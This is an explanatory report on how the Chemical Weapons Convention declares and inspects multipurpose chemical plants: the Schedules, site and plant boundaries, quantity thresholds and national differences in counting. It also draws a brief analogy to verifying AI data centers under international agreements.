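# How the Chemical Weapons Convention declares multipurpose chemical plants, and what its rules suggest for data centers with AI accelerators

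## The Convention and factories that make many products

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical factories to international inspectors, who check that nobody makes such weapons there. After about two decades of negotiation, it opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It binds 193 countries, called States Parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither.

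A State Party may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone, and it must destroy any that it owns. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty through its staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. By July 2023 the States Parties had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles, according to the OPCW background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW has since put more emphasis on preventing the weapons' return, as it explains in its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025). That work involves ordinary industry, because any new weapons program would need chemicals and equipment that companies already buy and sell every day.

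### A weapon by its purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by interfering with life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. If these definitions alone determined what counts as a chemical weapon, much of the chemical industry would be making weapons. The treaty therefore counts toxic chemicals and precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for purposes it does not prohibit and their types and quantities fit those purposes.

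The permitted purposes are industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful uses; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. The treaty does not list forbidden purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this arrangement the general purpose criterion. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* pairs it with a "principle of consistency", which is the requirement about types and quantities.

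Chlorine is an example of how the rule works. Germany released it on the battlefield in 1915, yet it appears on none of the treaty's lists of chemicals. Waterworks and plastics makers use it lawfully in large volumes, but an army that fills shells with it has made a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers substances not yet invented, so a government cannot escape the ban by designing a new molecule.

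The quantity requirement matters as much in practice. A dye maker has an obvious reason to keep a few weeks' supply of a toxic intermediate, but it would need to explain why it had ten years' supply. Amounts are also easier to check than motives. Inspectors can read a tank gauge or compare purchase records with sales, but a solvent sample is chemically the same whether its owner intends to sell ink or mustard gas. A treaty based on purpose alone would therefore give inspectors very little to check.

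### Three Schedules

For that reason, the treaty has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states explicitly that the Schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons. The drafters sorted chemicals by weighing how useful each would be to a weapon maker against how much lawful industry needs it.

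Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for reasons such as close structural similarity to known agents, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, sulfur mustard, and ricin, a poison from castor beans. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that Schedule 1 would cover only a few American drug companies, which made toxic anticancer medicines. A State Party may keep at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and developing defenses.

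Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The best known is thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, which a chemist can turn into sulfur mustard in a single step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in very large quantities. One is phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals. Another is triethanolamine, an ingredient of personal care and automotive products that is also a precursor of one of the nitrogen mustards (OPCW, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents*, 2024).

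The lists are short, but many entries cover a whole family of molecules. The entry that contains sarin, for example, covers every variant with up to ten carbon atoms in one branch of the molecule. States Parties had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals*, available from India's treaty office, NACWC.

### Why multipurpose plants are hard to police

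A list of chemicals would mostly be enough if each factory made one product. Many large plants come close to this, continuously feeding raw material into a reactor to make a single commodity. But specialty chemicals are usually made in batches. Workers load a vessel with raw materials, take it through a series of temperatures and pressures, empty it, and then load it for a different product. Some firms do this to order, running one reaction on a customer's raw material and returning the result, a service called tolling. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 2,000 U.S. facilities that did at least some batch processing.

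A multipurpose plant can make a pesticide one month and a weapon precursor the next. Pesticides and chemical weapons also overlap in their chemistry. Phosphorus trichloride, on Schedule 3, is a raw material for both pesticides and nerve agents. Amiton, on Schedule 2, is a pesticide toxic enough to be a nerve agent.

Governments have exploited the overlap before. Dye factories supplied many of the chemical agents used in the First World War, and Saddam Hussein's government made chemical weapons in Iraqi pesticide plants. According to the National Research Council's workshop summary *The Global Movement and Tracking of Chemical Manufacturing Equipment* (2014), the treaty's negotiators had planned to cover only facilities known to make scheduled chemicals, but after the discoveries in Iraq they added a category for plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. In 2008 the OPCW's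 Director-General told governments that a number of these plants, with their multipurpose equipment and flexible piping, "could easily and quickly be re-configured" for chemical weapons.

"Easily" does not apply to every plant. The same workshop summary notes that making chemical weapons on a large scale takes corrosion-resistant coatings and double-walled piping, which is why many governments control exports of such equipment. An average solvent plant is therefore poorly suited to making sarin by the tonne. But many lawful plants handle corrosive materials and already own this equipment, and a company that closes a production line may sell its reactors to another firm or at auction. The Director-General's claim was only about some plants, so it is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to know which plants it covers.

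Nuclear weapons need a large, costly and specialised industrial base, so inspectors can concentrate on a few facilities. A maker of chemical weapons, by contrast, can use commercial equipment that almost any country can buy.

A ban on the equipment or the ingredients would close much of an industry that supplies drugs, plastics and crop protection. In 1991 the US industry alone shipped about $292 billion of products and employed almost 850,000 people. Watching every plant would also be impractical. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, with about a third of the world's production capacity, while the OPCW carried out only 4,891 industry inspections worldwide in the 28 years to August 2025. Plants could be fitted with permanent instruments to help with the shortage of inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a limited role for these alongside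 visits by people, but judged that a determined operator might tamper with them or deceive them.

In June 1991 the main American chemical trade association and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to open every plant capable of making weapon agents or their precursors to randomized inspection. Any one plant would then face a low chance of a visit, the burden would spread beyond the mostly Western makers of dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses), and a government could not count on an ordinary-looking factory to escape notice. In return, the companies wanted inspection procedures that protected their trade secrets. The US government at first favored the idea, then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites, and some developing countries feared it would harm their young chemical industries. The negotiators covered fewer plants than industry had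 proposed, but they kept the principle that many plants declare and inspectors visit a sample.

### From the company to the inspector

The treaty binds governments, and a company has to obey it only once its own country has passed a law requiring it to. Each State Party also sets up a National Authority, the government office that handles declarations and makes sure that inspections can go ahead. A company works out whether its activities are declarable and reports those that are to the National Authority, which sends the country's declarations to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat evaluates them, chooses sites and sends inspectors, who compare what they find with what the country declared.

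Declared sites fall into four categories. The Office of Technology Assessment made the table's estimates of American plants in 1993, before the treaty took effect. The reporting dates come from the OPCW note *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

| Category | What brings a site into it | US plants expected in 1993 | When the country reports |
|---|---|---|---|
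| Schedule 1 facility | Making Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes | A few drug companies | Plans by early October, results by 31 March |
| Schedule 2 plant site | Producing, processing or consuming Schedule 2 chemicals | 200 to 300 | Plans by 1 November, results by 31 March |
| Schedule 3 plant site | Producing Schedule 3 chemicals | About 1,000 | Plans by 1 November, results by 31 March |
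| Other chemical production facility (OCPF) | Producing large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals | At least 10,000 | Updated list by 31 March |

In every category except Schedule 1, a site counts only if it exceeds a yearly quantity that depends on the chemical. Before inspectors arrive at a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site, they have both its plan for the year and the result, and can ask why the two differ. For an OCPF, they have only an account of the previous year. OCPFs are by far the largest group and the one the OPCW knows least about. Some countries have nothing else to inspect. Estonia's only entry in the declarations for 2024, for example, was an update to its list of OCPFs.

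Countries also report national totals for the production and trade of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The UK government tells firms that contributing to these totals does not by itself make them liable to inspection.

The declaration system depends on companies recognising that the rules apply to them. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the coming treaty, and 110 took part. Many small producers did not know that the treaty covered them. Some countries also lack comprehensive laws to carry out the Convention. Of the 24 countries in a United Nations conference on the Middle East, 14 have comprehensive legislation, and the other ten have partial legislation or none. Two of the countries without any have not joined the treaty.

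Declarations also arrive late. By 31 March 2026, a year after the deadline, 101 countries had filed their declarations of past activities for 2024, a quarter of them late. Belgium filed one day late, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026. Of the 101 countries, 11 had nothing to declare. A country that files nothing may also have no declarable industry, or it may not have checked whether it does.

A false declaration is more serious than a late one. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the Technical Secretariat verified their destruction in January 2016. The Secretariat could never establish that the declaration was complete, and it later documented repeated chemical attacks that took place after Syria had joined, some of which it attributed to the Syrian armed forces. Syria's declaration concerned a military program, and routine visits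 to industry have a more modest aim, but the case shows the limit of any system that starts from what a government chooses to report. When a State Party has suspicions of this kind about another, the treaty lets it demand a short-notice challenge inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop. As of October 2025, no State Party had ever requested one.

Designers of international AI agreements face a similar question about data centers. The same accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic AI needs, can train a powerful model one month and answer customers' queries or run weather simulations the next, so it is hard to tell from the hardware alone what it is being used for. To borrow from the chemical rules, negotiators would first have to settle what counts as one site, which the Convention does with three nested definitions.

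## Plant site, plant and unit: where a declared facility begins and ends

The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), which sets out how declarations and inspections work, defines unit, plant and plant site. A unit is the set of equipment, including vessels, needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. Production means making the chemical by a reaction, processing means a physical step such as purifying it, and consumption means turning it into another chemical. A plant is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" with one or more units in it. A plant site is "the local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control", along with any layers of management in between.

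Suppose a pesticide company has two production buildings, a laboratory and a boiler house on one piece of land. A reactor with its pumps and condenser is a unit. Each production building, with its control room and storage tanks, is a plant. The whole works, including the boiler house that supplies steam to both buildings, is the plant site. The annex gives examples of the supporting facilities that belong to a plant and those that belong to a site.

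| Level | Other names in the annex | Supporting facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Production unit, process unit | None |
| Plant | Production facility, workshop | Small office, storage for raw materials and products, waste handling, control laboratory, first aid, records of declared chemicals |
| Plant site | Works, factory | Main offices, repair shops, medical centre, utilities, central laboratory, research laboratories, central waste treatment, warehouses |

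Some of the key terms in these definitions are themselves undefined. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for National Authorities, repeats the definitions without explaining operational control, and lists the meaning of "plant" among the common problems in OCPF declarations. Governments have had to work out the details. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies how to draw the lines in a bulletin, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). This is one country's interpretation, and the Bureau admits that a single guide can hardly suit every facility.

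### How to draw the lines

Under the Bureau's method, a company identifies the units that handle the declared chemical and declares the whole self-contained building or area containing them as the plant. Companies often declare too little. In a multipurpose building with many reactors, some declare only the reactors that made the declared chemical, but the Bureau generally counts the whole building. In continuous production, units further up or down the line belong to the plant even if the declared chemical never passes through them. This broad definition suits batch chemistry because workers can move a process from one reactor to a neighboring one.

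One plant can also fall under several sets of rules. A line that makes a Schedule 3 chemical in its first unit and turns it into a Schedule 2 chemical in the next is still a single plant. A line that makes chemicals from different Schedules at different times of year is also a single plant. The OPCW calls both mixed plants, and the country declares them under each set of rules that applies.

Building extensions are harder to judge. If a company enlarges a building and runs the old and new parts together, the whole structure is probably one plant. If the new wing only shares a wall with the old one, or has its own crew and foreman, the Bureau accepts that there might be two plants. It decides such cases individually.

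The annex lists laboratories, stores and waste treatment under both the plant and the plant site, so a company has to decide where each of its own belongs. The Bureau counts a facility as part of the plant only if it is inside or directly attached to the plant's building and serves that plant's operations. A warehouse across the yard is part of the site but not the plant, even if it holds drums of the declared chemical.

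The Bureau considers operational control the most important element of the site definition, although the treaty has no criteria for it. The Bureau advises looking for whoever is responsible for the budget, profits or costs, production planning and decisions across the plants. That is usually someone above a plant supervisor, such as the head of a business group within a large company. Ownership alone does not determine operational control, because one company can have several independently run groups on the same land.

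After finding that person or group, the company works back down the organization chart and includes every plant under the same control, even those that make nothing declarable. It then adds the shared facilities that support any of those plants.

If operational control alone defined a site, some sites would be very large, since the head of a worldwide urethane business may run plants on three continents. The requirement of local integration limits a site to plants in one place, which the Bureau takes to mean a single contiguous area. If a plant ships a chemical in drums by truck to another plant across town, the second plant is outside the site, even if both have the same owner.

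Other countries word the test differently. Germany places the duty to declare on whoever operates a works. The Swiss ordinance published by LexFind (2013) defines a works as several plants that belong together locally, without mentioning control. Read literally, this definition could group the plants of neighboring companies into one works where the American test would separate them, though "belong together" could also be read more narrowly.

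### What each level decides

Every declaration covers a plant site. For an OCPF, the country gives the site's name, owner or operator, address and main activities, but only an approximate number of the plants that make the relevant chemicals, and it does not have to say where on the site they are. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, it also names each declared plant, gives its building number if there is one, and describes what it does. For a Schedule 2 plant, it adds the production capacity and whether the plant is dedicated to the declared chemical or multipurpose. Inspectors going to an OCPF may therefore have to find out after they arrive which plants make the relevant chemicals and where they are.

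The levels also determine how a company adds up its production. Under the OCPF rules, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, a company totals its ordinary organic chemicals across the entire site, and the declaration threshold is 200 tonnes a year. For organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF chemicals), a site is declarable if any one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. A site where ten plants each made 25 tonnes of different ordinary organic chemicals would therefore be declarable, but a site where two plants each made 25 tonnes of the same PSF chemical would not be if it made nothing else.

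For Schedule 2 chemicals, the treaty refers to sites that "comprise one or more plant(s) which produced, processed or consumed" more than the threshold. This could mean that one plant must exceed the threshold by itself or that several may exceed it together, and governments have read it both ways. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants that made 50, 30 and 45 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold. In Britain the site must declare, because the total is 125 kg. The German government's regulation, the *Ausführungsverordnung zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1996), requires at least one plant to exceed the threshold, so the same site in Germany would not have to declare.

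The two countries differ in the same way on the higher inspection threshold. A site could therefore be subject to routine Schedule 2 inspections in Britain but not in Germany, even with identical equipment and output. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule is as ambiguous as the treaty, applying the threshold "at one or more plants on your plant site". The OPCW's handbook does not require countries to adopt either interpretation, since it is non-binding and acknowledges existing national law.

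The line between two plants can also change a site's total. Under the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for discrete organic chemicals (DOC) and PSF-chemicals* (2025), an organic intermediate does not count if it stays in one plant until it becomes the final organic product. If it moves to another plant on the site for the next step, both the intermediate and the final product count. Suppose a company makes 110 tonnes of an intermediate and turns all of it into 120 tonnes of product. The same process totals 120 tonnes in one plant, which is below the threshold, and 230 tonnes in two, which is above it.

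### A shared fence, a road, a contract and a sale

Many chemical companies rent space in a chemical park, where tenants share steam, waste treatment and a perimeter fence. Under the Bureau's test, each company that controls its own plants has its own site and declares for itself, even inside the same fence. Tenants or sister businesses that deal with each other by contract are separate and declare separately, even if they have the same parent company. The company that runs the park has nothing to declare under the production rules unless it also makes declarable chemicals.

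Shared steam and waste plants are harder to assign to a single site. The Bureau says that shared facilities need not be under the same control as the plants they serve, so a central waste works can belong to several tenants' sites at once. British guidance does make control matter in at least one case. It treats a third party's warehouse inside the perimeter as off-site when the operator does not control it, and requires the operator to declare an organic intermediate stored there because inspectors could not check it. That rule is about counting intermediates and may not settle what belongs to the site for other purposes.

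Site names can also be misleading in parks. The Bureau gives the hypothetical example of "Happy Family Chemicals", which has a large complex in Springfield where only the agrochemicals group has a site to declare. The name "Springfield Plant" on the form would appear to cover the whole complex, so the company should name the group and be ready to prove the boundary with signs, contracts, records and organization charts. India relies less on the company's own labels. According to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, the government's chemicals department assigns each declared site a code. The guidelines describe a plant as a self-contained production facility or area, of which a factory may have several.

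If a company has works on both sides of a public road, it may be unclear whether it has one site or two, though it has to declare either way if its output is large enough. The annex has no rule about roads. The Bureau's word "contiguous" could exclude the far side, but its only example is a plant across town that receives drums by truck. Pipes over the road, a shared control room and a single production plan would all be good evidence of integration. The British guidance refers to a "non-contiguous part of the declared plant site", so under that guidance a site can have a detached part, although intermediates stored there count as off-site. The National Authority has to decide, and the decision matters most to a company with, say, 120 tonnes of organic production on each side, which exceeds the 200-tonne threshold only if the two sides count as one site.

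The treaty's definitions imply that in contract manufacture, the company that runs the reactors makes the declaration. A toller that makes a client's product on its own premises produces the chemical at its own site, whoever owns the raw materials. The German wording, "whoever operates a works", has the same result. The client declares only what its own plants do, such as consuming a Schedule 2 chemical that the toller delivers. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the annex requires the country to report whether the product went to other industry, a trader or elsewhere, but not to name a domestic client.

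The boundary is less clear when a contractor runs a plant inside the client's works. The British Schedule 2 form has a line for a plant's operator where a subcontractor or subsidiary runs it, so the plant stays within the client's site. The Bureau would first consider who directs the output. If the client's managers decide what the plant makes, it is part of their site, but if the contractor only sells to them under an agreement between equals, the plant is a separate site. A contractor that manages its own budget but makes only what the client orders fits neither description well. The American regulation does not help much here, because it makes "the owner, operator, or senior management official" responsible for filing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Who submits declarations, reports, and advance notifications*. An earlier draft, the Bureau of Export Administration's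 *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), named only the operator.

If a plant site is sold mid-year, its production count should not restart, because the annex attaches production to the site and the calendar year. The annex does not specify who files the declaration. Under American rules for organic chemicals, in the eCFR's *Amended declaration*, the buyer can declare the entire year if it has the seller's records, or each owner can declare the months in which it owned the site. If they declare separately, and the seller made 120 tonnes before July and the buyer 130 tonnes afterwards, both must file even though neither passed 200 tonnes alone. The Bureau returns the forms only if the combined amount is also too low to require a declaration.

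Both companies must also notify the Bureau of the sale within 30 days, and the seller must say whether it sold all or part of the site. The site keeps its code number unless several buyers divide it, in which case the Bureau issues new ones. Dividing a site can end the requirement to declare its production. A site that makes 300 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals is declarable, but if three independent companies each buy a third of it and output stays the same, none of them has to declare in later years.

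### Wide and narrow boundaries

A company has some freedom to choose its site boundaries and may prefer narrow ones. Splitting a works into several small sites may leave some of them below the 200-tonne total. It also keeps neighboring plants, and their trade secrets, outside the site that inspectors visit. If the boundary is wide, inspectors can ask about those plants when something at the declared plant needs explaining.

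But small sites can multiply the visits. The Bureau describes a complex with four business groups that declares 20 plant sites. All 20 might be inspected separately, where four would have been enough. A good report on a larger site covers more activities and can reduce the chance of a return visit. A boundary that is too tight can also prevent inspectors from finishing their work, which leads to arguments and an unfavorable report. To discourage contrived boundaries, the Bureau expects a company to use the same management level throughout a complex, so it cannot draw one site around a business group and the next around a single department.

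The incentives are different for the plant. Inspectors have free access to a declared Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant and more limited access to the rest of the site. A company that carelessly lists its central warehouse and research laboratory as part of the plant gives inspectors free access to them too. Drawing the plant too small also creates work, because the company must then show that each fragment's activities match its declaration.

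These drawbacks discourage narrow boundaries mainly at sites that inspectors are likely to visit anyway. They do little to deter a company whose narrow boundary takes it below the threshold, since routine inspectors won't visit it. That leaves the National Authority to check the boundary, and it may have to rely on the company's own organization chart. The government also has an interest in where the boundary falls, because the yearly limit on OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections in its country rises with the number of sites it declares, up to a ceiling.

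## Quantity thresholds for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals

Once a company knows the boundaries of its plants and site, it adds up how much of each listed chemical it handled in the year. If the amount exceeds the declaration threshold, the country must report the site to the OPCW. If it exceeds the higher inspection threshold, the OPCW may also send inspectors. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets both thresholds, in Part VII for Schedule 2 and in Part VIII for Schedule 3.

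Schedule 2 has three pairs of thresholds because its chemicals differ so much in danger. Part A lists three toxic chemicals. BZ, which is marked with an asterisk and has the lowest thresholds, incapacitates people by making them delirious. The other two are the pesticide amiton and PFIB, a poisonous gas that forms as a by-product of making non-stick plastics. Part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol.

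| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Activities that count | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A*: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next |
| Schedule 2A: PFIB, amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next |
| Schedule 2B: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing, consumption | Previous three and next |
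| Schedule 3: 17 chemicals, including phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in aggregate | Production only | Previous one and next |

Declaration thresholds apply separately to each chemical and, in the United States, to each activity. *Part 713*, the Schedule 2 regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the example of a plant that made 800 kg of thiodiglycol and consumed 300 kg in the same year. The plant has nothing to declare, because neither activity exceeded one tonne.

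Under the Schedule 2 rules, a site that exceeds the threshold in one year must be declared for that year and the next two. If a plant made 1.2 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2023 and none afterwards, its country still had to declare the site for 2024 and 2025, with a production figure of zero. This suits batch manufacture, where a company may make a chemical in one campaign and not again for two years. With a shorter window, the site would go undeclared between campaigns even though it kept the equipment and the skills. A Schedule 3 site no longer has to be declared after a single year below the threshold, unless it expects to exceed the threshold again in the next year.

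Some sites that handle large amounts of these chemicals are not declared. Only production counts for Schedule 3, so a company that makes phosgene declares its plant, but a customer that turns the phosgene into plastics does not. Storage does not count for either Schedule. According to the OPCW's handbook, a site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical is not declarable, and repackaging a chemical for distribution does not count as processing it. A trader's warehouse could therefore hold fifty tonnes of thiodiglycol without being a declared site. If the thiodiglycol came from abroad, it would appear only in the country's import total.

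### Why there are two thresholds

The treaty does not explain why it has two tiers, but the reason is probably that a declaration only requires some paperwork from a company, while an inspection takes several inspectors to the site for days. Under Part VII, the OPCW must inspect every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold within a year of its first declaration, and must keep inspecting it afterwards. If the inspection threshold for precursors were one tonne, the OPCW would have to inspect even small users, and if the declaration threshold were ten tonnes, a site that made nine would not have to be declared.

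The lower tier also gives some warning. When a site's plans change during the year so that it will cross either threshold, its country must tell the OPCW at least five days before the new activity begins. Many of these notices come late, and the OPCW often learns of the change from the next year's declaration or from its own inspectors.

The OPCW has to know whether a site is above or below the upper threshold. If an error in a declaration makes this impossible to tell, the Technical Secretariat asks the country to clarify. It sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council if it has no answer after 90 days.

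The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and less than seven times for Schedule 3 chemicals. The Schedule 3 thresholds are much higher, in line with the principle in OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* that the rules are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk. Even so, the 30-tonne declaration threshold for Schedule 3 is small for a chemical that industry makes by the thousand tonnes.

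The thresholds leave few sites to declare. India, which has a large chemical industry, had 41 Schedule 2 facilities, 39 Schedule 3 facilities and 574 OCPFs on its list for 2019, according to NACWC's *Declarations*. In Britain, nine organisations declared Schedule 2 activities in 2025 and none declared Schedule 3 production, which 14 had declared in 1998. These figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Another 253 British organisations reported smaller quantities, or trade, for the national totals. Worldwide, only 38 countries met the November 2025 deadline for declaring their plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites in 2026, and three of those expected to have no declarable activity, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). Many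 other countries probably have no such sites, though the list does not separate them from countries that were late.

### Exact amounts and ranges

For each Schedule 2 chemical above the threshold, the country declares the amount the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, to three significant figures. Only the chemical itself counts, so a site that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65 percent solution reports 7.80 tonnes. For Schedule 3, the country picks a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

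The difference comes from how inspectors use the numbers. At a Schedule 2 site, they must check that the declared quantities are correct and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical to weapons. They do this by comparing what came in and what the site made with what it used, sold and still has in stock. This comparison can reveal that 500 kg of a precursor is missing if the declared figures are exact, but not if they are given as a range 800 tonnes wide.

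Exact figures would be less useful for a Schedule 3 chemical made in bulk, since normal measurement error on thousands of tonnes could exceed the amount a weapon maker would need. They would also show competitors how much a plant sells. Ranges reduce paperwork too. A Schedule 2 site has to amend its plans whenever it expects to make more than it declared, but a Schedule 3 site that planned to make 250 tonnes and ends up making 900 does not have to amend anything, because both figures are in the same range.

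Exact figures are not widely shared, even for Schedule 2. Any State Party can ask the Technical Secretariat for the list of declared sites, with their locations, main activities and chemicals, but Part VII leaves yearly quantities and production capacities off that list. National Authorities may know more about Schedule 3 chemicals than they pass on. In Britain, for example, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) requires companies to give the total amount they expect to make.

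### Counting by plant or by site

If two plants on one site each make 0.8 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year, the company has nothing to declare under the American rule, although the site makes 1.6 tonnes of a chemical with a one-tonne threshold. A site where a single plant makes 1.2 tonnes is declarable, even though its total is lower.

The opening words of the American regulation leave this unclear, but a later paragraph specifies that one plant must exceed the threshold by itself, as in Germany. Britain adds up the amounts from all plants on a site, so the company with the two smaller plants would have to declare there. The amounts declared for a site also differ, because an American company leaves out any plant that was below the threshold, whereas the UK government tells companies to include it.

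| Production in one year | Amount that counts in the United States | Amount that counts in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol: two plants, 0.8 tonnes each | None | 1.6 tonnes |
| Thiodiglycol: one plant, 1.2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
| Thiodiglycol: one plant, 1.2 tonnes; another, 0.8 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes | 2.0 tonnes |
| Phosgene: one plant, 190 tonnes; another, 25 tonnes | 190 tonnes | 215 tonnes |
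| Phosgene: seven plants, 29 tonnes each | None | 203 tonnes |

The last two rows matter most, because they decide whether inspectors can visit. For Schedule 3, the American rule in eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* adds plants together for the 200-tonne inspection threshold, but only plants that each made more than 30 tonnes. Both phosgene sites would therefore be open to inspection in Britain but not in the United States. A site with seven small phosgene plants would be unusual, but one with a main plant and a small second plant is fairly ordinary.

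The treaty's wording gives the American method some support. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* refers to 200 tonnes "aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold of 30 tonnes", which can be read as an instruction to ignore smaller amounts. It is less clear whether different Schedule 3 chemicals count together toward the 200 tonnes. The British form uses the phrase "a Schedule 3 chemical", while NACWC's guidelines for Indian companies refer to 200 tonnes of "Schedule 3 chemicals". A site that makes 120 tonnes each of phosgene and phosphorus trichloride might be treated differently in the two countries.

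Counting by site fits the treaty's purpose better. Two drums of precursor are equally useful to a weapon maker whether they come from one building or two, since a truck can bring them together in minutes. The main argument for counting by plant is that it spares small producers, but the benefit seems small. Britain uses the stricter site count and still had only nine Schedule 2 declarations in 2025. Differences in counting also make national lists hard to compare, since a country may declare more sites only because it counts differently.

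### Chemicals in mixtures

Scheduled chemicals often occur diluted in solutions, formulated products and waste streams. Part VII exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical unless the chemical would be easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk. Part VIII has a similar exemption for Schedule 3. Neither part defines a low concentration as a percentage. The treaty left that to the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all member countries, which took more than twelve years to finish setting the limits.

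The commission that prepared for the OPCW's opening in 1997 did not resolve when countries must declare mixtures containing low concentrations of scheduled chemicals. By April 1998, the Director-General was reporting that countries applied different rules. In July 1999, the Conference agreed on a principle in OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations, Including in Mixtures* (1999). A country must declare a mixture only if the weight of the scheduled chemical in it exceeds the declaration threshold and the chemical's concentration exceeds a limit, but the decision did not set that limit.

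In May 2000, the Conference adopted OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3*, under which mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration. Suppose a plant processed 800 kg of pure thiodiglycol and another 300 kg in a mixture. If the mixture was 32 percent thiodiglycol, the plant processed 1,100 kg and is declarable. If it was 25 percent, only the 800 kg counts, which is below the threshold.

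Thirty percent would have been a very loose limit for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A, so the Conference asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to study them. The board reported in February 2001. Governments were supposed to decide on a limit that year, but in April 2008 a review conference "noted with concern" that they still had not. Money was probably one obstacle, because a low limit would cover companies that have only a trace of PFIB in their waste. Governments finally decided in December 2009, and their decision refers to the "economic and administrative implications" for States Parties.

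That decision, OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009), works in bands:

- A mixture with 1 percent or less of the chemical needs no declaration, whatever its weight.
- Between 1 and 10 percent, it needs none if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and 1 tonne for PFIB or amiton.
- Above 10 percent, the ordinary declaration thresholds of 1 kg and 100 kg apply.

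In the middle concentration band, the declaration and inspection thresholds are the same. A site with 600 kg of PFIB in a 5 percent stream declares nothing, but at 1.1 tonnes it must declare and is open to inspection. The lowest band is a compromise. Although the treaty's test depends on both ease of recovery and total weight, a plant could send 20 tonnes of PFIB a year through a 0.9 percent stream without declaring it.

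Under the decision, countries were to apply the new limits "as soon as practicable". A review conference in 2013 asked for fuller implementation. In July 2025 the Technical Secretariat was still asking governments, through the OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had put the limits into law.

The United States is one country whose rules differ from the agreed limits. Its regulation, as of April 2026, ignores any mixture with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2A chemical. For small amounts this gives the same result as the 2009 decision, so a plant with 130 kg of PFIB at 8 percent declares nothing under either. For 5 tonnes of PFIB at 8 percent, the decision calls for a declaration and the American rule does not. The gap is wider for Schedule 3, where the American rule counts only mixtures of 80 percent or more, while the agreed limit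 is 30 percent. As written, that rule would let a plant make 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at 50 percent concentration without declaring it.

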